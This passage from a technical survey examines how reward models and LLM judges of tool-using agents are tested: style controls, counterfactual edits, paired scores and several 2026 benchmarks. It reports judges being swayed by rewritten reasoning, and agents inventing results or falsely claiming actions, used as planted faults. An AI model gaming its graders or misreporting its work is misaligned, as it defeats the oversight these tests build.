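- If y lacks the property, d = r(x, Re(y, 1)) − r(x, Re(Re(y, 1), 0)).

The RATE estimate is the average of d over all responses. If a response is long, for example, the model shortens it and then lengthens the short version again. In that case, d is the score of the re-lengthened version minus the score of the short one.

Reber and colleagues tested the method on a property that shouldn't matter, namely whether a film review starts with a vowel. They added typos only to the reviews that did, and had GPT-4o rewrite each review so that it no longer started with a vowel, then rewrite it again so that it did. GPT-4o also corrected the typos, although nobody had asked it to. For one review, FsfairX gave these scores:

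| Version | Starts with a vowel | Typos | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | Yes | Yes | −7.6 |
| Rewrite | No | No | −5.6 |
| Rewrite of the rewrite | Yes | No | −5.6 |

Comparing the original with its rewrite suggests that starting with a vowel lowers the score by 2.0 points, but the typos caused the whole difference. Comparing the two rewrites gives the correct effect, 0. As Reber and colleagues added more typos across the dataset, the single-rewrite estimate moved further from zero, while the RATE estimate stayed close to it.

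The cancellation depends on two assumptions. One is that the score is a sum of two parts:

r = A(x, w, z) + B(x, u)

z stands for everything the rewriter leaves alone, such as the topic, and u for whatever it changes by accident, such as typos. The other assumption is that these accidental changes follow the same distribution whether the rewriter is adding the property or removing it. Both versions come from the rewriter, so B has the same average in each and cancels when we subtract. This leaves the average of A(x, 1, z) − A(x, 0, z), which is the effect of the property itself. Reber and colleagues prove that the estimate is then unbiased if scores are bounded and responses are sampled independently. They present the assumptions as sufficient conditions, so the method may also work when the assumptions don't hold exactly.

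Length is a difficult case for the second assumption. Shortening a response removes details, and lengthening it again requires the model to supply details that are no longer in the text. An error that the summary dropped won't come back, and the longer version may contain a new one. RATE therefore deals with the rewriter's marks better than with lost errors. To catch lost errors, someone has to check each rewrite and discard the pairs in which the chosen response is no longer right or the rejected one is no longer wrong.

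Reber and colleagues found that length affected several leading graders of the time much less than a simple comparison of long and short responses suggests. They conclude that much of what developers call length bias may come from how developers measure it. This can be consistent with RM-Bench, where FsfairX ranks only 19% of the hard chat pairs correctly, because RATE measures how far style moves the score, while hard accuracy measures whether style outweighs a particular error. In the Schrödinger example, the error lowers the score by only 0.01, so almost any preference for length would outweigh it.

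The two methods agree better about OffsetBias, a grader built to reduce several of FsfairX's biases. It scored 39% on RM-Bench's hard chat pairs, compared with FsfairX's 19%, but still usually chose the more elaborate wrong answer. RATE also suggests that OffsetBias reduced length bias by less than it first appears, and that it may penalise complex responses as a side effect.

RATE is fairly cheap, since rewriting 25,000 film reviews twice cost about $60. But it estimates only an average effect, so the estimate could be zero for a grader that rewards length in some responses and penalises it in others.

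### Style controls for actions

Agent actions suit this design better than chat responses in one respect, because a tool call is separate from the text around it and a rewriter can change the text without touching the error. In the running example, the call with 5 players stays wrong however the agent introduces it. A developer could write three introductions for each call (a few words, a full explanation, and a full explanation with formatting) and fill in the same 3 by 3 matrix. The introductions shouldn't mention the number of players or claim that the agent has checked anything, since either would add evidence about quality.

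A script can even change the style of the call itself without introducing errors. Many tools accept named arguments in any order, so putting player_count first or last doesn't change what the call does. If the reference author always put it first, a developer could test how much the grader relies on that habit by putting it first in only the wrong call for half of the pairs and in only the right call for the other half. The developer could do the same with optional fields, as long as the added values are the tool's defaults.

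The table lists four controls for actions and whole trajectories. None of the existing tests covers every combination of styles for the two members of a pair.

| Control | What must stay the same | Tests as of late 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Same calls, different narration | Every action and every result | Yes, with judges of web agents |
| Matched number of steps | The task | Partial: one benchmark balances total length, and one probe has no published agent results |
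| Matched reasoning length | The facts and plans in the reasoning | None found |
| Harmless steps in another order | The outcome and everything the agent learns | None found, though one test reorders the pictures of a run |

The clearest result comes from *Gaming the Judge* (2026), where changing only the style of an agent's reasoning, with its actions and observations fixed, raised judges' rate of approving failed runs by 5 to 10 percentage points.

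*AgentVidBench* (2026), a benchmark of questions about videos, ran a cruder test on another judge, which scores runs against a list of milestones. The test used 50 invented trajectories that confidently stated the correct answer but contained no tool calls. The judge gave these an average of 0.096, compared with 0.758 for real runs on the same questions, and scored every real run above every invented one. Confident text couldn't replace evidence for this judge. But a run without any tool calls is easy to spot, so the result doesn't rule out that narration would affect the scores when both runs contain evidence.

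The number of steps matters because some judges appear to reward effort. In tasks that needed no tools, Wang, Hu and colleagues found that judges often marked down direct answers and preferred agents that made unnecessary tool calls. These pairs resemble RM-Bench's hard pairs, since the longer run is the worse one, but they don't isolate length because a judge might wrongly rate the tool calls as useful. Pairs with the same number of steps would remove step count as a cue. Comparing a grader's accuracy on matched and unmatched pairs from the same tasks would then show how much the grader had relied on step count, though some of the difference could come from the matched pairs being harder.

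*BabelJudge* (KC, 2026) defines a more direct measure. A script appends redundant, repeated steps to a good trajectory, and the measure is how often the judge prefers the padded version to the original. KC reports no results for trajectories, only for the equivalent test on text answers with one small judge. That judge preferred the padded answer in 7.5% of 40 English comparisons and 25% of 40 Hindi ones.

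To match reasoning length, a developer could have a language model rewrite the reasoning of both runs to about the same number of tokens. Rewriting both, as RATE does, keeps artifacts of the rewriting from appearing in only one run. The main difficulty, which also affects RM-Bench's summaries, is that a shorter version may leave out a mistake in the agent's reasoning that makes its next action wrong.

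Reordering needs more care, because two steps can be swapped only if neither changes what the other depends on. An agent can look up a game's rules and its list of players in either order, but it can't submit a form before filling it in. The developer should run the reordered steps in the environment and record the new results, because moving text around in the transcript could produce an impossible run, which a grader would be right to mark down.

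The closest published test changes how a run is shown but not the order of its actions. In *Towards Reliable VLM Judges*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026) showed judges pictures of an agent moving through a simple grid world and asked whether it had succeeded. They varied the order of the numbered pictures, the drawing style and the wording of the prompt, and compared one combined image with separate images of the same run. GPT-4o recognised 28% of successful runs from the combined image and 78% from the separate ones. The scores differ in steps of about one eighteenth, so the sample was probably only around 18 runs, but a difference this large is unlikely to be chance.

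GPT-5.4 gave the same verdict in both layouts every time, mainly because it nearly always answered "failure". It recognised only 6% of the successful runs in either layout. A stable verdict is therefore good evidence only if the same judge changes its verdict when an edit changes the outcome.

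## Does the verdict flip when a small edit makes an action wrong?

A counterfactual edit turns a good action into a bad one by changing a single detail, so a grader that judges quality should change its verdict. Changing 6 players to 5 plants a wrong argument, and other faults need slightly different edits:

| Edit | Before | After | How to confirm that the edit does harm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong argument | The call sets player_count to 6 | The call sets it to 5 | Run both calls and compare the games with the request |
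| Stale constraint | The user adds a seventh person, and the call sets 7 | The call still sets 6 | Run both calls and compare the games with the latest request |
| Missing precondition | The agent checks that the game allows six players, then creates it | The agent creates it without checking | Apply a rule that requires the check |
| Invented result | The agent tells the user that it has created the game | The agent adds that it has sent invitations | Search the record for a call that sent them |

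Two of the edits, the wrong argument and the stale constraint, change the action itself. The missing precondition removes an action, and the invented result changes only what the agent tells the user.

### Checking that the edit does harm

Running the edited call is the most direct test, but it can't catch every fault. If the game does allow six players, an agent that skips checking this ends up with the same game. *Can LLM Judges Catch Unsafe Clinical Actions?* (Ghafouri, 2026) reports this problem with agents that place orders in simulated patient records. One of the edits deleted a required laboratory check from 38 correct runs. The benchmark's own grader still accepted all 38, while a checker with rules about the required steps rejected every one. But that checker accepted all 60 runs in which an edit had put in the wrong code for a test, drug or referral, and the benchmark's grader caught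 those.

Editing an action in the middle of a run causes another difficulty, because the results recorded after the original action no longer follow from the edited one. The developer has to end both runs at that step or execute the rest again. *Dream2Discern* (2026) re-executes the rest, using maths and coding agents. A language model that saw only the task and the history so far proposed a different action. The researchers replayed the earlier actions, substituted the proposed one, let the agents continue, and checked the final result against program tests or reference answers. Four attempts on each of 128 runs produced 326 continuations with verified outcomes.

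Some of these continuations may succeed, since an agent may recover from a bad action and some of the proposed actions may be better than the original. A single outcome is also weak evidence about the edited action, because it also depends on what the agent did afterwards. Continuing several times from both the original and the edited action would give a fairer comparison.

Some faults, such as a research agent overstating its evidence, take a reader's judgement to detect. In *Time to REFLECT* (2026), a language model inserts one named failure into a good run by a research agent. A model supervised by people first checks that the original doesn't already contain that failure, and automatic filters then discard pairs with no substantive change or with formatting artefacts. A person who reads both versions without knowing which was edited can confirm that the edit made the run worse.

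### Giving credit only for two right verdicts

A judge that reads one run at a time and flags every run as faulty gets a perfect score if the developer counts only the faults it catches. Mohammadi (2026), in *trajectory-judge*, found a judge that flagged nearly every run. The test used a simulated customer-support desk, with 100 correct runs by a script and 300 runs in which an injector had planted one fault each. This judge, which had 8 billion parameters, flagged 99% of the faulty runs and all 100 correct ones. A judge with 14 billion parameters flagged only 86% of the faulty runs but none of the correct ones.

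A paired score prevents this by crediting the judge only when it gets both members of a pair right:

paired score = (1/n) Σ A·R

The sum runs over n pairs. For each pair, A is 1 if the judge accepts the correct run and 0 otherwise, and R is 1 if the judge rejects the faulty run and 0 otherwise. A judge that accepts every run or rejects every run scores 0%. Tossing a coin for each run scores 25% on average.

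Mohammadi and Ghafouri report a related measure called paired discrimination, which is the share of faulty runs that the judge flags minus the share of matching correct runs that it flags. Pairs in which the judge flags both runs add equally to the two shares and cancel out, which leaves

paired discrimination = share of pairs with both verdicts right − share with both wrong

A coin toss therefore scores 0 on this measure, which makes the measure better than the paired score for comparing a judge with guessing. The paired score measures how often both verdicts are correct.

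### Which faults do judges catch?

Ghafouri made 416 faulty runs from 193 correct ones and tested six open-weight judges on them. When the judges could see the whole run, they flagged 84% of the faulty runs on average, and their paired discrimination was 0.75. They flagged between 93% and 99% of the runs with a wrong patient, dose, unit or code. They did worse when an order contradicted a laboratory result (78%) or when the agent falsely claimed to have placed an order (80%).

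The judges flagged 95% of skipped laboratory checks, but paired discrimination for this fault was at most 0.74. They must therefore also have flagged at least a fifth of the correct runs that those faulty runs came from, which the catch rate alone would not show.

The judges flagged only 49% of misreported values, the lowest rate for any fault. They sometimes noticed the error but still called the run safe. Ghafouri read 40 explanations for safe verdicts, and in nine of them the judge wrote that the reported value contradicted the record.

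Mohammadi found a similar weakness by adding one of four invented claims to the agent's final reply. The 14-billion-parameter judge flagged a promised voucher in all 8 runs, but flagged the other three claims in only 1 of 42. It missed a claim that the agent had cancelled a subscription, although the record mentioned no subscription. A developer who tested only the voucher claim would have concluded that this judge reliably catches invented claims.

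The judges' performance depended heavily on what they were shown. When Ghafouri showed them only the task and the final answer, they flagged 56% of the correct runs and no larger a share of the faulty runs in which the fault had left the answer unchanged. Adding the patient records' responses to the agent's calls raised paired discrimination by 0.39. Adding the agent's reasoning as well gave no overall benefit and lowered discrimination on misreported values by 0.18. This fits the result in *Gaming the Judge*, where rewritten reasoning led judges to approve more failed runs.

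In both studies, the researchers prompted existing language models, one of them tuned for medicine, to look for faults. The results show which faults a prompted judge can miss, but they aren't evidence about graders trained on action pairs.

### Plan-RewardBench

Trained graders do appear in Plan-RewardBench, the benchmark of Wang and colleagues. It has 1,171 trajectory pairs in four families:

- In safety refusal (51 pairs), the agent should turn down harmful requests and help with harmless ones.
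- In tool irrelevance (275 pairs), none of the available tools can help, so the agent should answer directly or admit what it can't do.
- In complex planning (484 pairs), the agent has to combine several tool calls, sometimes while the user changes the request.
- In error recovery (361 pairs), a tool fails or returns nothing, and the agent has to find out why and adapt.

Ordinary runs supply 70% of the trajectories, minimal edits by a language model 22%, and rule-based changes 8%. Three language models scored each trajectory from 1 to 5, and the median became its label. A further review dealt with large disagreements and ties, and the researchers discarded any cases that remained unclear. Another model then compared the two trajectories in each pair directly, and the pair stayed in the benchmark only if this comparison agreed with the scores.

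Two people independently chose the better trajectory in 291 of the pairs. Their agreement beyond chance, measured by Cohen's kappa (0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement), ranged from 0.71 for planning to 0.86 for safety. This suggests that the question usually has a clear answer, but it doesn't show how often the models' labels match that answer.

No grader did well across the board:

| Grader | Average | Hard multi-turn planning | Error recovery | Safety refusal |
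|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen-Plus (prompted judge) | 70.0% | 68.8% | 73.8% | 55.9% |
| Inf-ORM, Llama 3.1 70B (trained) | 69.2% | 65.0% | 69.8% | 58.5% |
| GPT-5 (prompted judge) | 68.5% | 45.8% | 69.4% | 84.8% |
| Skywork-V2, Llama 3.1 8B (trained) | 65.9% | 61.4% | 65.1% | 53.9% |

The best average was 69.96%, compared with 50% for guessing. The Skywork-V2 grader averages 92.8% on RM-Bench, so its ability to find small errors in chat responses carried over poorly to agents' runs. Some of the gap may come from the labels, which are harder to check here than in RM-Bench.

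The ranking of the prompted judges should be read with some caution because Wang and colleagues tested some of the models that had helped write the trajectories, though they used separate models to label them. Qwen-Plus, which came first, had produced some of the trajectories, and GPT-5 had made some of the minimal edits. This could have raised or lowered their scores, depending on whether their own writing was more often in the chosen or the rejected trajectory.

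Several of the failures involve faults that a counterfactual edit can isolate. When a user changed a request partway through, weak judges often preferred the agent that completed the original plan. In error recovery, judges tended to reward an agent for trying again even when it repeated the failed call unchanged. In safety refusal, they preferred an agent that said it lacked the tools to one that refused because the request was harmful. They also missed a final violation that followed many helpful turns. Wang and colleagues describe these patterns but don't say how often each occurred.

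Plan-RewardBench is better at testing how a grader reads an agent's account than how it judges single actions, because its minimal edits don't change the recorded tool calls. In the running example, such an edit could make the agent tell the user that the game is for five people when the call still contains 6. A grader can catch this by comparing the text with the record, but it might still miss a wrong number in the call itself. Some of the rule-based changes alter calls, but they produce only 8% of the trajectories.

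Length is also a problem in the safety family, where rejected trajectories average 2,233 tokens and chosen ones 1,219. Excluding the 619 tokens of tool descriptions in both averages, the rejected runs are about 2.7 times as long. In the other six groups of pairs, the averages differ by about 5% or less. The difference in the safety family makes sense because refusing takes fewer words than complying. In one pair, the user wants to disable a badge check on hospital tablets, and the rejected agent supplies a script that does it.

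Even so, a grader that preferred shorter runs might do well in this family without recognising any harm. The average lengths alone aren't enough to tell, because a few very long runs could account for the gap. A baseline given only the length of each run would show how well a grader could score by counting tokens. The trained graders that output a score clearly didn't use length successfully, as their accuracy was between 49% and 59%. With 51 pairs, the margin of error is about 14 points, so these results are consistent with guessing.

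The appendices break accuracy down by number of turns. For runs with more than 30 turns, prompted judges averaged 65.8% and trained graders that output scores averaged 52.0%. There is no breakdown by how the rejected trajectory was made. One would be very useful, because a grader that did much better on edited trajectories than on ordinary failures might be detecting the edits.

### When the untouched copy always wins

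KC's BabelJudge relies entirely on edits. A script damages a reference trajectory in one of nine ways, and the untouched reference is always the right choice. For most of these edits, a grader could pick the reference without knowing what the user wanted:

| What the script does | Possible cue that doesn't depend on the request |
|---|---|
| Shifts a number or reverses a string in an argument | A reversed string is usually not a word |
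| Replaces a tool's name with another from the same run | The arguments don't fit the tool |
| Inserts a call to an invented tool | The agent has no such tool |
| Removes a required argument | The call breaks the tool's specification |
| Adds a nonsense argument | The call breaks the tool's specification |
| Drops a reasoning step before the last one | The next step refers to something missing |
| Changes the result that a tool returned | The result disagrees with later steps |
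| Cuts the run off halfway | The run has no ending |
| Repeats steps at the end | The run contains duplicates |

Some of these cues are also real faults. A grader should reject a call to a tool that doesn't exist, whatever the user asked for. But a high score on such edits wouldn't show that the grader can tell a game for six from a game for five. The agent isn't responsible for what a tool returns, so when the edit changes a tool's result, the label makes sense only if the agent then handles that result badly.

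Only the test on text answers has published results. In that test, KC's judge chose the untouched English answer 81.5% of the time, but it gave the same verdict when the order of the answers was swapped for only 63% of the pairs. These figures come from ten reference answers, so they are weak evidence about other judges.

Edits can leave cues even when the researcher replays them carefully. In 75 of the faulty runs in *trajectory-judge*, the injector changed the refund or its preconditions but kept the agent's original reply. The reply stated the authorised amount, while the record showed a refund of the full order price. When Mohammadi let a language model run the support desk, all 20 of its refund replies stated the amount it had refunded. A judge could catch the edited runs through a mismatch that this agent never produced. Ghafouri prevented such mismatches by updating the final answer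 whenever it mentioned an edited value.

There is some evidence that judges catch planted faults more easily than natural ones. The 14-billion-parameter judge flagged 44 of 50 runs that the injector had ended too early, but only 6 of 13 that the language model had itself ended too early. The comparison is rough because the natural failures were few and took a different form. The same model also drove the agent and judged it, which could have made the judge more lenient.

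A developer can use harmless edits of the same size to measure the effect of tampering itself. Suppose that changing 6 to 5 lowers a grader's score by 1.0, and that changing the game's title, which the user left open, lowers it by 0.8. Then only 0.2 of the drop comes from the wrong number. Ghafouri included 60 harmless edits, which reordered the fields in a request or added a trailing zero to a number, and found that they barely affected the judges' discrimination. This result is more reassuring for faults that change a single value than for faults that delete a whole call, where a fairer control would delete a redundant call.

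Harmless edits should also look as suspicious as harmful ones. *Harmony Harness* (2026) describes a system that rewrites the software around an agent and uses a judge to reject rewrites that help only on the benchmark. Its controls include rewrites that look tailored to the benchmark but are sound in general. If the judge wrongly rejected these, a test that measured false alarms only on unmodified software would not detect it. For tool calls, the equivalent might be an unusual argument that the user asked for.

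Making edits in both directions addresses the cause of the problem, because the untouched copy no longer always wins. The script can correct an agent's own wrong call, changing 5 players to 6. Or it can keep both calls and change the request from six people to five, so that the edited call becomes the right one. Changing the request is cleaner because the calls stay exactly the same, while damaging and repairing calls can leave different traces in them.

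This also extends the paired score to graders that compare two calls without accepting or rejecting either. The grader gets credit only if it prefers the call with 6 when the user wants six players and the call with 5 when the user wants five. As in the swap test, a grader that looks only at the calls gets one of the two comparisons right, so its paired score is 0.

A partial-input baseline, trained on the calls without the requests, can catch cues that the developer didn't think of. If the script always lowers numbers, the baseline will learn to prefer the call with the larger number. Raising half of the numbers instead removes that cue. The baseline can miss cues that depend on both the call and the request, so edits in both directions are worth making even when it finds none.

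### The same actions in a different world

GridWM-Judge, the grid-world benchmark of Zhang and colleagues, avoids most tampering cues by keeping the actions the same and changing the world. A planner finds a sequence of actions that completes a task in a simulator. The researchers then change something in the starting position so that the same sequence fails, and the simulator confirms both outcomes. In one task, the agent sees an object, walks down a corridor and must choose the matching object at the end. Swapping the two objects at the end makes the same walk lead to the wrong one.

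The two runs contain identical actions, so a judge that looks only at the actions can't tell them apart. A judge also can't rely on traces of editing, because the simulator drew both sets of pictures. However, in several of the six environments, the change can remove the goal or target object, and a judge could learn to look for a missing object without following the agent. A missing object is real evidence of failure, but it makes the test easier than the corridor task, where both objects are still there.

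The same idea would work for tool calls. If the tool that looks up the rules returns a maximum of five players instead of eight, the unchanged call for six becomes wrong. The developer would have to rerun the call to record the new response.

Zhang and colleagues state the principle behind the benchmark as a conditional independence:

V ⟂ φ | s

V is the judge's verdict, s is what happened in the run, and φ is how the run is presented. If s is fixed, V should not change with the layout, drawing style or wording of the prompt. A judge that always gives the same verdict meets this condition, so a reliable judge must also accept the successful run and reject its matched failure.

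Both kinds of failure appear in a test with 18 pairs. The first two columns of results come from the layout that combines all the pictures in one image, and the last compares it with separate images:

| Judge | Successful runs accepted | Both verdicts right | Same verdict in both layouts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-32B | 100% | 0% | 67% |
| GPT-5.4 | 6% | 6% | 100% |
| GPT-4o | 28% | 22% | 71% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 72% | 67% | 71% |

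Qwen3-32B accepted every success and rejected none of the matched failures, so it would have looked perfect in a test that used only successful runs. GPT-5.4 nearly always answered "failure" and would have ranked first on stability alone. Gemini 3 Flash had by far the best paired score of the four, even though it changed its verdict between layouts fairly often.

GPT-5.4's tendency to answer "failure" largely disappeared in a 442-pair version of this test, where the model accepted 52% of the successes and had a paired score of 31%. The 18 pairs illustrate the problem well but are a poor basis for judging a particular model.

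In another test, with 432 pairs, the judges also saw an example of a successful run. The last two columns follow from the other three:

| Judge | Successes accepted | Failures rejected | Both right | Both wrong | Paired discrimination |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash | 97.2% | 63.7% | 61.3% | 0.4% | 0.61 |
| GPT-5.4 | 72.0% | 53.0% | 32.2% | 7.2% | 0.25 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 11.3% | 93.3% | 8.8% | 4.2% | 0.05 |
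| Qwen3-32B | 100% | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0.00 |

GPT-5.4 averages 62.5% accuracy on single runs, but it gets both verdicts right in only about a third of the pairs, not far above the 25% expected from random guessing. Claude Sonnet 4.6 rejects nearly every run, which is mostly why it rejects nearly every failure.

The paired score is also less sensitive to how strict a judge is. When Zhang and colleagues asked GPT-5.4 for a structured explanation instead of a direct answer, the share of successes it accepted fell from 83% to 45%, and the share of failures it rejected rose from 54% to 88%. Its paired score rose only from 37% to 40%. But the same change raised Claude Sonnet 4.6's paired score from 22% to 54%, so a low score can reflect the prompt as well as the model.

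A judge that can't read the pictures will fail these tests however well it reasons, so GridWM-Judge includes perception controls. In one, the judge describes a single scene. GPT-5.4's descriptions averaged 62% when scored part by part, but only 11% of them scored 90% or more. In another, the judge has to say which object the agent picked up first, or what has since happened to it. The best judge, Gemini 3 Flash, was right 70% of the time.

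The most informative control gives the judge selected facts about the run as text, without revealing the goal or the outcome. On 98 pairs, GPT-5.4's paired score rose from 47% with pictures to 77% with these facts. Gemini 3.1 Pro's rose from 60% to 93%, and reached 99% with both pictures and facts. Much of the failure on pictures therefore seems to come from difficulty reading the scene and working out the goal. Graders that read text logs don't have to interpret images, so their scores could be considerably higher.

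Another task tests whether a judge uses the action. The judge sees the current scene, an action and four possible next scenes, and picks the one that follows. The researchers then replace the action with a wrong one, or hide it, and measure how far accuracy falls. Shuffling the actions changed accuracy by no more than four percentage points for any of the ten judges. But accuracy with the correct action was only 17% to 28%, and guessing gives 25%, so there was little accuracy to lose. The judges may have ignored the actions, but this result can't show whether a judge that understood the scenes would have used them.

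## Does accuracy hold on pairs built in another way?

A grader that catches planted errors may only have learned to recognise how a script plants them. A developer can check this by testing the grader on pairs built by a different procedure. If the grader judges quality, its accuracy should change only as much as the difference in difficulty explains. Its accuracy should fall further if it relies on traces the script leaves, because another procedure leaves different traces or none.

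### Reading a train-by-test table

The results of a cross-construction test fit in a table with a row for each training construction and a column for each test construction. The top row is for the untrained base model, the language model that every grader started from. The numbers below are invented. In the one-source column, the same agent wrote both actions in each pair. In the reversed column, the agent wrote the right action and the reference author wrote the wrong one.

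| Trained on | Reference against sampled | Correction against failed | One source | Reversed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing (base model) | 68% | 59% | 66% | 64% |
| Reference against sampled | 94% | 60% | 67% | 21% |
| Correction against failed | 69% | 92% | 66% | 65% |
| One source | 80% | 72% | 79% | 77% |

The grader trained on pairs of a reference action and a sampled one has the highest accuracy on held-out pairs built like its training pairs, 94%. But it picks the better of two actions by the same agent 67% of the time, about as often as the untrained model. The grader with the lowest held-out accuracy, 79%, is the best at ranking an agent's own candidate actions.

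The trained grader's accuracy drops from 94% to 60% on corrections, but the untrained model gets only 59% there, so those pairs are hard and training made almost no difference. On reversed pairs, the untrained model gets 64% and the trained grader 21%, so training made accuracy much worse.

A score well below 50% is also hard to explain without a shortcut. Difficult pairs pull accuracy towards 50%, and so do random label errors. If a share e of the labels is wrong, a grader with true accuracy a will appear to score

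a(1 − e) + (1 − a)e

With a = 80% and e = 10%, that is 74%. As long as fewer than half the labels are wrong, a grader that is right more than half the time stays above 50%. A grader falls clearly below 50% only if it follows some feature that points to the rejected action, as the toy grader did when its accuracy fell from 95% to 0%. The developer should first rule out a scoring fault, such as counting unreadable answers as wrong.

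A language model can compare two actions before any grader training, so its answers can fill the top row. A Bradley–Terry grader's scoring layer starts with arbitrary weights, so a developer can instead check which action the base model assigns a higher probability.

### ToolPRMBench: from corrections to reference actions

The closest published test on agent actions is *ToolPRMBench*, which contains 984 action pairs (987 by the count in its appendix). Li, Yao and colleagues built the pairs from four tool-use benchmarks (BFCL, ToolSandbox, GTA and ToolTalk) using two procedures.

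In offline sampling, the researchers placed a model at one step of a benchmark's reference run and asked it for the next action. They used rules to compare the action's tool name and main arguments with those of the reference action. If the two actions were equivalent, they dropped the step. Otherwise, they labeled the reference action as chosen and the model's action as rejected.

In online sampling, an agent attempted the whole task, and the researchers kept only its failed runs. A language model read each failed run alongside a reference run or a list of milestones, found the first wrong step and wrote a correction. The correction became the chosen action, and the agent's action became the rejected one.

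Both procedures can produce wrong labels. A sampled action may be a valid alternative to the reference, and the annotating model may identify the wrong step as the mistake. The researchers therefore had GPT-5, Gemini 3 Flash and Claude Haiku 4.5 vote on whether the chosen action in each pair was strictly better. They kept pairs with three votes in favour, discarded those with none, and had people check some of the rest. In a random sample of 100 verified pairs, the models' verdicts matched human verdicts 96% of the time.

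The BFCL labels look less certain than the 96% figure suggests, because GPT-5 and Claude Haiku 4.5 later scored 44.1% and 45.9% on the BFCL pairs, although both had voted on the labels. The vote asked whether a named action was better, which may have encouraged agreement. Alternatively, many BFCL pairs may have come from split votes.

Li, Yao and colleagues trained three graders from Qwen3-4B, a model with 4 billion parameters, on 542 pairs from BFCL and ToolSandbox. All three read both actions in random order and name the better one:

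- The verdict-only grader learned to output the label by supervised fine-tuning.
- The reasoning grader learned to write a short rationale before the label, imitating rationales by GPT-5-mini.
- The reinforcement-trained grader started from a supervised grader. It then wrote eight attempts for each pair and received a reward of 1 for each correct verdict.

The researchers kept all pairs from the same instruction together, in either the training data or the test data. They used no pairs from GTA or ToolTalk for this training.

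| Grader | BFCL (111 test pairs) | ToolSandbox (130) | GTA (118) | ToolTalk (86) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained Qwen3-4B | 30.1% | 37.8% | 63.5% | 66.2% |
| Verdict only | 47.7% | 77.7% | 38.1% | 65.1% |
| Reasoning | 57.7% | 83.0% | 55.1% | 56.9% |
| Reinforcement-trained | 86.4% | 70.0% | 84.7% | 73.3% |

The untrained model's accuracy averaged 64.9% over GTA and ToolTalk. The verdict-only grader averaged 51.6% (20.4% lower in relative terms), the reasoning grader 56.0% (13.6% lower), and the reinforcement-trained grader 79.0% (21.8% higher). Nearly all of the verdict-only grader's drop came from GTA, where it got about 30 fewer pairs right than the untrained model, compared with one fewer on ToolTalk.

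The tasks changed along with the construction, and either change could have caused these falls, so they don't establish that the graders learned a construction shortcut. Li, Yao and colleagues describe online sampling only for interactive benchmarks such as BFCL and ToolSandbox, and their appendix contains annotation prompts for only those two, so the GTA and ToolTalk pairs are presumably all offline. If so, the graders trained at least partly on corrections and were then scored on pairs that set a reference action against a sampled one. The tools also differed, and the kinds of error probably did too.

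The verdict-only grader's 38.1% on GTA has a 95% confidence interval of about 29% to 47%, so it is probably below chance, which difficulty alone can't explain. The grader may have learned to prefer text that reads like the annotating model's. That preference would favour the rejected actions in GTA, because they come from a model while the chosen ones come from the benchmark's own reference runs. But the grader scored 65.1% on the ToolTalk pairs, which were presumably built the same way, so something specific to GTA must also be involved.

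The grader may have learned a habit that the training tasks reward. In one BFCL pair, the user wants to copy files into a folder, but the copy command accepts only names in the current directory. The chosen action changes directory first, while the rejected one passes full file paths. A grader that learned to favour preparatory steps would do badly on pairs where the reference action does the task directly. There is no evidence that this happened in GTA, but reading the pairs that the grader got wrong would be a quick check.

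Li, Yao and colleagues conclude that reinforcement learning reduces reliance on spurious correlations. The GTA result fits that, although a reward for correct verdicts doesn't itself penalise shortcuts. But the reinforcement-trained grader did worse than both supervised graders on ToolSandbox. It scored 86.4% on BFCL, nearly twice GPT-5's score, perhaps because it learned BFCL's unusual tool rules or a regularity in the corrections. An action-only baseline on the BFCL pairs would help distinguish these explanations.

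The researchers also trained graders on pairs built a third way, by having a language model insert an error into a reference run from GTA or ToolTalk. On GTA, the verdict-only and reinforcement-trained graders both improved by more than 22% in relative terms. The baseline is probably the untrained model, whose accuracy would rise from 63.5% to about 78%, because a 22% gain on the earlier reinforcement-trained grader's 84.7% would exceed 100%. On ToolTalk, the verdict-only grader got slightly worse and the reinforcement-trained one barely improved.

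The GTA result suggests that training on inserted errors can help a grader detect a model's own errors. But the training and test pairs share tasks, and their chosen actions come from the same source. If those actions also came from the same reference runs, the right answers were already in the grader's training data.

### How much of a fall is normal?

Chat graders lose accuracy on unfamiliar datasets even when their training labels are good. Le, Cao and colleagues (2026), in *When In-Distribution Gains Fail*, trained graders on one preference dataset and tested them on others. The table shows their results for a Bradley–Terry grader with 8 billion parameters, trained each time on the dataset's own labels:

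| Trained on | HelpSteer3 | Anthropic Helpful | UltraFeedback |
|---|---|---|---|
| HelpSteer3 | 79.3% | 61.0% | 73.5% |
| Anthropic Helpful | 67.8% | 72.6% | 71.5% |
| UltraFeedback | 71.3% | 64.7% | 77.3% |

In every column, the grader trained on that column's dataset does best, and the others trail it by 4 to 12 percentage points. All three datasets are about helpfulness, but they differ in most other ways. The average prompt has 565 tokens in HelpSteer3 and 162 in Anthropic Helpful. Several people graded each HelpSteer3 pair, while UltraFeedback's labels come from GPT-4 ratings. The chosen response is the longer one in 56% to 59% of pairs in each dataset, so a simple preference for longer responses can't explain the drops by helping on one dataset and hurting on another.

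Le and colleagues mainly studied weak-to-strong training, where a small grader labels new pairs and a larger grader learns from those labels. Across two model families and six datasets, the larger grader scored 6.4 points lower on an unfamiliar dataset than a grader trained on that dataset's own labels. With good labels for the original dataset, it would still have scored 5.2 points lower, so the small grader's mistakes explain only about a fifth of the gap. When they added a penalty for moving too far from the base model's internal representations, the gap shrank to 5.5 points.

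They acknowledge that prompts, response sources and labelling rules all change at once, so the results can't show which of them matters. Some of the loss in accuracy may be legitimate, because if the people behind two datasets wanted different things, a grader that learned one group's preferences perfectly would still disagree with the other group. Tool calls with checkable outcomes mostly avoid this problem, since whether a game has six players, for example, doesn't depend on anyone's preferences.

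*OSReward* (Sun, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) reports a more encouraging result for graders of computer-use agents. These graders judge whether a single run succeeded, so the test doesn't involve pairs. The benchmark has 1,019 runs. People vetted every instruction, and three annotators labelled each run, with senior reviewers settling disagreements. The training set uses more synthesised material. Models wrote about 25% of the Ubuntu and Windows instructions and about 10% of the web ones, in some cases to fit actions that an agent had already taken. Strong judges supplied the labels, and the researchers kept only runs on which those judges largely agreed.

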